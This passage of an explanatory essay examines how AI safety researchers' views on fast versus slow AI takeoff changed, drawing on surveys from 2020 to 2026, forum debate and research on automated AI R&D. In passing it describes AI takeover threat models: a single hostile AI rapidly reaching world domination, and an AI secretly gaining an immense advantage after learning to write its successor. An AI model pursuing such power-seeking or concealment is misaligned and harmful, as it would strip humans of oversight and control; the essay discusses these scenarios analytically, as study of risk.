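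*Sense of coherence and attrition during four-year follow-up* recommends tracing employees who leave, though temporary contracts and high turnover make this harder. Even without interviews, a reliable count of those who left would narrow the range of views they could have held.

In the first history, 17 of the 38 stayers (45%) originally expected a fast takeoff, and the views of the 12 leavers are unknown. The share before the exits was 34% if none of the 12 expected a fast takeoff and 58% if all of them did, so the exits could have raised the share by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 13. Outsiders have no count of the staff who left MIRI around December 2020, so they cannot calculate even a range this wide for those departures.

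## Surveys of takeoff and risk beliefs before and after the departures

Nobody asked AI safety researchers the same question about takeoff both before and after most of the departures, so there is no measure of how the departures affected opinion on it. Researchers have answered several surveys since 2020, but mostly about how likely a catastrophe is or when AGI will arrive, and neither answer shows how fast a person expects takeoff to be.

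### No baseline from 2015

The surveys closest to 2015 covered AI experts in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Respondents in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for those in ordinary technical research. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,634 experts in 2016 and 2017. Only a few dozen people worked on AI safety then, so these results are a poor guide to what safety researchers thought.

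For safety researchers themselves, there are only impressions. Christiano wrote in 2018 that "lots" of them strongly opposed his view of takeoff, which leaves the proportion unclear. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had made a more precise guess in 2017, about risk rather than takeoff, after talking to a researcher at another organisation. He thought that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future.

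### Bensinger's survey of 2021

Four years later, Bensinger (2021) roughly tested his guess in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He sent two questions to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. He got 44 replies. He asked how likely the future is to be drastically worse because humanity does too little technical safety research, and how likely it is to be drastically worse because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

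Only 27 respondents named their employer, and five of them worked at MIRI. In comments on the EA Forum copy of the survey, Bensinger broke down the answers to the second question by employer. The mean was 80% at MIRI, 21% at OpenAI, 28% among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, and 45% among those who named none. The sample was small enough that leaving out the five from MIRI would lower the overall mean from 40% to about 35%.

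Bensinger's prediction was inaccurate. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of his five organisations, 11 (58%) answered the first question with a figure above 10%. With only 19 people, the margin of error puts the share between about 34% and 80%, which barely excludes his prediction. Bensinger thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he also doubted that his original claim had been right.

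None of these figures measures takeoff. A respondent who answered 80% might have expected a sudden seizure of power or decades of gradual handover.

### The scenario closest to fast takeoff

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers at MIRI and many other organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of several routes to it.

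In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". Two other scenarios came from an essay by Christiano. In one, many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically. In the other, AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people have lost some of their influence over the future. The remaining categories were war, deliberate misuse and anything else.

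The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios. For "Superintelligence", half of the answers fell between 5% and 20%, though at least one respondent gave 70% or more. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenario is an imperfect measure of belief in fast takeoff, because someone who expected several AI systems to advance rapidly together would have put that probability elsewhere.

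Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This is the most useful result for the question of attrition, because these people had stayed, so attrition cannot explain the change. But Clarke and colleagues warned that the drop does not necessarily mean respondents found fast takeoff less plausible. Most of the competing scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years, and adding new catastrophe scenarios reduces the share assigned to an old one.

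Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10%, with 8 points from the "Superintelligence" scenario and 2 from everything else, so the scenario's share is 80%. The researcher then reads about other dangers and adds 10 points for them. The total risk is now 20% and the scenario's share has halved to 40%, although the researcher considers the scenario as likely as before.

The survey also missed people who had already left. If all 75 respondents answered this question, about 52 had lowered their estimates. At least 30 people would have had to leave to make those 52 a minority of respondents and leavers combined, even if none of the leavers had lowered their estimates before going. That much attrition is possible, but nothing on record suggests it.

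Clarke and colleagues also found much less pessimism than Bensinger did. Their respondents gave AI a median 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with a mean of 23%, although their definition included war and misuse. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. Bensinger pointed out that 14 of the answer options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The two surveys were nine months apart, and their medians differed by a factor of two or three. Comparing different surveys from different years therefore cannot isolate the effect of a few dozen departures.

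### Surveys since 2023

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, but only about timelines, so the poll does not show how many expected a fast takeoff. Their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

In early 2024 AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers how far they agreed with various statements. They generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment before AGI, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Most did not expect AGI within five years, and they responded similarly to a statement about superintelligence within five years. Their degrees of agreement don't show how long they expected the gap between AGI and superintelligence to be, which would be a direct measure of takeoff.

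The same respondents wrongly thought that most other researchers expected AGI within five years, and they underestimated how hopeful others were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrived. This is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of what most people in the field believed about takeoff, even if that person worked in the field.

*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 people in the field, but it cannot fill the gap either. Not every interview covered every topic, so the number of people who raised an opinion does not show how many disagreed with it.

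The most recent survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), covers attendees of a summit on existential risk run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In February 2026, 59 of them agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and nine of them put it at 70% or higher. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. People with shorter timelines tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The survey included no question about takeoff.

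| Survey | Who answered | Main subject | Was takeoff measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | 75 of 135 contacted | Routes to catastrophe | Indirectly, through one scenario |
| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 contacted | Risk | No |
| MIRI, autumn 2023 | Most of its researchers | Timelines | No |
| AE Studio, early 2024 | About 125, recruited on forums | State of the field, timelines | No |
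| *Survey of AI safety leaders*, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Risk, timelines, priorities | No |

### People who changed their minds

If departures did not make the slow-takeoff view more common, the obvious alternative is that people were persuaded of it. One EA Forum user had mostly believed for years in a fast takeoff that would leave one AI project dominating the world, but had become "at least half-persuaded" of a slow takeoff with many competing systems. The user had much less idea what effective altruists should do about a slow takeoff. In about 2019, a LessWrong commenter reported that many researchers they had spoken to doubted that a single project could leap ahead of the rest of the world.

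Another LessWrong user thought that gradual takeoff had gone from a minority to a majority position on the site, mainly because of Christiano. The user added that the majority was not overwhelming and that opinion among alignment researchers might differ. The only data the user could recall came from a thread where readers had entered their predictions. Claims that most of the field believed in slow takeoff by about 2022 are based largely on impressions like this.

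These converts are anonymous, and dated statements by named researchers who changed camps are scarce. This may be partly because many people never fully belonged to either camp. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano himself gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A researcher whose estimate for fast takeoff fell from 60% to 40% would have moved to the slow camp, but might not have considered the change large enough to announce.

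The gradual improvement of language models may have persuaded some people to expect a gradual takeoff. A forum reader who later reviewed part of the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano judged Christiano's predictions mildly better, because Christiano had expected more investment and revenue before AGI and smoother progress in coding. The reader found it hard to be sure, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

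Leading believers in fast takeoff interpreted the same models differently. Yudkowsky told Bankless in 2023 that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was "a big leap forward", and that ChatGPT was a commercial version of a leap that had already happened in the laboratory. Some at MIRI came to think it more plausible, after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Step-by-step progress therefore made some MIRI staff more pessimistic, and there is no sign that it persuaded them takeoff would be slow.

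The effects of persuasion and withdrawal on people's beliefs are also hard to separate. One forum user broadly accepted the arguments for gradual takeoff but had not fully adopted the view, because many people still believed in a fast one. Someone who defers to others in this way will probably move further once those people leave or go quiet. In the same period, a MIRI staff member conceded that the most prominent defenders of fast takeoff were at MIRI and had not found time to write a thorough response to the case against it. Some readers may have changed their minds partly because nobody had answered Christiano at length.

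### Newcomers, funders and employers

Newcomers could have changed the balance of beliefs in the field even if nobody already in it changed their mind. Most people in the field in 2022 had joined since 2017. By then they could read about several routes to catastrophe, whereas in 2012 the case for concern rested much more heavily on an intelligence explosion.

The early emphasis on fast takeoff may have determined who joined the field. A forum commenter complained that prominent advocates tended to focus on the one argument they were most confident in, such as fast takeoff. People who found that argument unconvincing would have lost interest before hearing any others. The first generation of researchers would then have contained an unusually large share of fast-takeoff believers. Once other arguments became available, that share would have fallen as more typical people joined, even if no one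 resigned. This explanation fits the little that is known about the field's early years.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) shows how much researchers' workplaces can matter to their views. It is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. A doctoral student said that raising such ideas in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at one of the companies said that its leaders brought the subject up themselves and encouraged staff to think about it.

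If employers had the same influence between 2015 and 2022, recruits from university machine learning departments would have arrived sceptical of sudden jumps. This is speculation, because the interviews took place years later and most interviewees were not safety researchers. Opinions also varied within workplaces. One company scientist criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected something much more gradual.

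There is less evidence that funders favoured one view. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, employed Tom Davidson when he produced an influential takeoff model in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the model predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. But Open Philanthropy had also made the largest grant MIRI had received up to 2020. That makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy was trying to deny funding to the fast-takeoff side, although a preference could still have affected smaller grants to people less well known than Yudkowsky.

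### Arguments about who gets selected

On the forums, the more developed argument about selection is that sceptics drop out. *But have they engaged with the arguments?* describes how this could happen with any unusual belief. People hear a first round of arguments, and by chance each argument seems stronger or weaker to them than it is. Those who are unimpressed stop there. The others raise objections, hear replies and decide again whether to continue. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the conclusion, even if the arguments are mediocre.

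For example, if half of the listeners drop out in each round, only 125 of 1,000 remain after three rounds. All 125 found the case convincing each time, and an outsider who consulted only these experts would find them nearly unanimous.

One reader objected that if a claim is false, people who keep investigating it will eventually hear its weaker arguments and the best counterarguments, and may end up with more accurate beliefs than those who left early. The filter is strongest when people commit to a cause after only a few rounds, for example by taking a job in it.

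A related dispute on the EA Forum concerned whether people hear more reasons to worry about AI than reasons to relax. A defender of the field said that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments, and that people had by then put a lot of effort into both sides. A critic replied that MIRI was an organisation that promoted concern about AI, and that no equivalent organisation argued against that concern.

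The respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders* were plainly selected in part by their beliefs about AI. One commenter noted that people who think AGI is far off are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that those who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend a summit like the one surveyed. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of respondents gave median dates from about 2045 to after 2120 for the automation of all tasks or occupations. The middle half of the summit respondents gave median dates from 2031 to 2036 for AGI, under a somewhat easier definition.

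Other critics thought the summit also filtered out some kinds of pessimist. One commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a particular social circle, which the commenter thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another listed five groups outside that circle, including people close to MIRI and people close to PauseAI. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. So people who expect a fast takeoff could be rarer at such a summit than in the field, even if none of them had quit.

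Much less has been written about the idea that exhausted pessimists or fast-takeoff believers left the field and so shifted its average. The closest forum argument is that pessimists stay silent. Under his 2021 survey, Bensinger suggested that optimists were more likely than pessimists to publish their estimates, because calling a risk low but worth attention sounds more sober and scientific than predicting doom. He added that pessimists might also fear causing a panic or a race to build AI first. One respondent to the August 2020 survey said they felt uneasy answering 65% to questions where they expected many reputable effective altruists to answer 10%, even though they thought the survey was anonymous.

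Another commenter objected that if embarrassment lowered public estimates, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced lower figures than Bensinger's. Two of those surveys covered rather different groups of people, so the objection is only moderately strong. Both commenters were discussing risk. Reluctance to publish would not make researchers leave their jobs, but it could make pessimism look rarer in print than it was.

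### Leavers compared with stayers

The direct test of attrition would compare the takeoff views of leavers and stayers. Of the people described earlier, those who clearly stopped AI safety work for a time gave no view on takeoff when they explained why, so no confirmed leaver's view is known.

Counting anyone who scaled back or left an employer adds two cases, Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. Both expected AI to improve itself rapidly, but both kept working on AI risk. Their views are on record because they are known for their forecasts. Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's outlook, stayed throughout.

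The rate among stayers is also missing, because the surveys included no question about it. Two cases are too few to establish a difference, even if both people had left the field permanently.

### Takeoff opinion in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing much of AI research, and the old distinction between fast and slow takeoff was harder to apply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

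They think this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances arrive within months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. A year earlier, in 2025, some academics still considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion disreputable.

The argument depends on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI means more and better researchers, but each further improvement is also harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added research effort and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress stays steady. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. Estimates from historical data range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks,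 progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

There may well be other bottlenecks. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Large training runs can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They say productivity gains had not yet reached the necessary threshold, though newer systems were probably approaching it.

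This is close to fast takeoff in speed, but the path to it is more gradual than the one Yudkowsky described to Bankless. He imagined an AI in a laboratory crossing a critical threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI, and secretly gaining an immense advantage. In 2026 AI was already helping to write its successors, and companies were publishing figures on how much of the work it did. Secrecy could still return later. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI capable of such research for internal use.

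Davidson co-wrote the 2026 paper, though his 2023 model was a leading example of what people called slow takeoff. He may not have changed his mind, since he already considered "slow" a misnomer in 2023, and in his model significantly superhuman AI arrived within a year of AI being able to do every job. Some of the field's apparent move back towards fast takeoff may come from people describing much the same forecast in more alarming words.

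Shorter timelines have also pushed people towards expecting a fast takeoff. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. One forum argument supposes that AGI arrives in 2030. On Christiano's view, output should then double during 2029, after doubling between 2025 and 2028. With the summit's median of 2033 instead, the four-year doubling would fall between 2028 and 2031, so growth would have to reach around 19% a year almost at once. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant thought that takeoff had already begun, in an uneven form that earlier models had missed. Another replied that the economy had hardly changed, so a takeoff starting now would be fast by Christiano's definition.

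In a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that his estimate of the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was close to that of a model by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. He put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. The group's forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are much less certain than its reputation suggests. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from 2027 to 2195.

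Sixteen of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues still included technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology as a whole, since physical experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. A researcher can therefore expect software to improve explosively while the rest of the world changes over years. The slow-takeoff majority that people described in about 2022 may not have lasted, but without a survey that has separate questions about software and the wider world, nobody can say what most researchers now expect.
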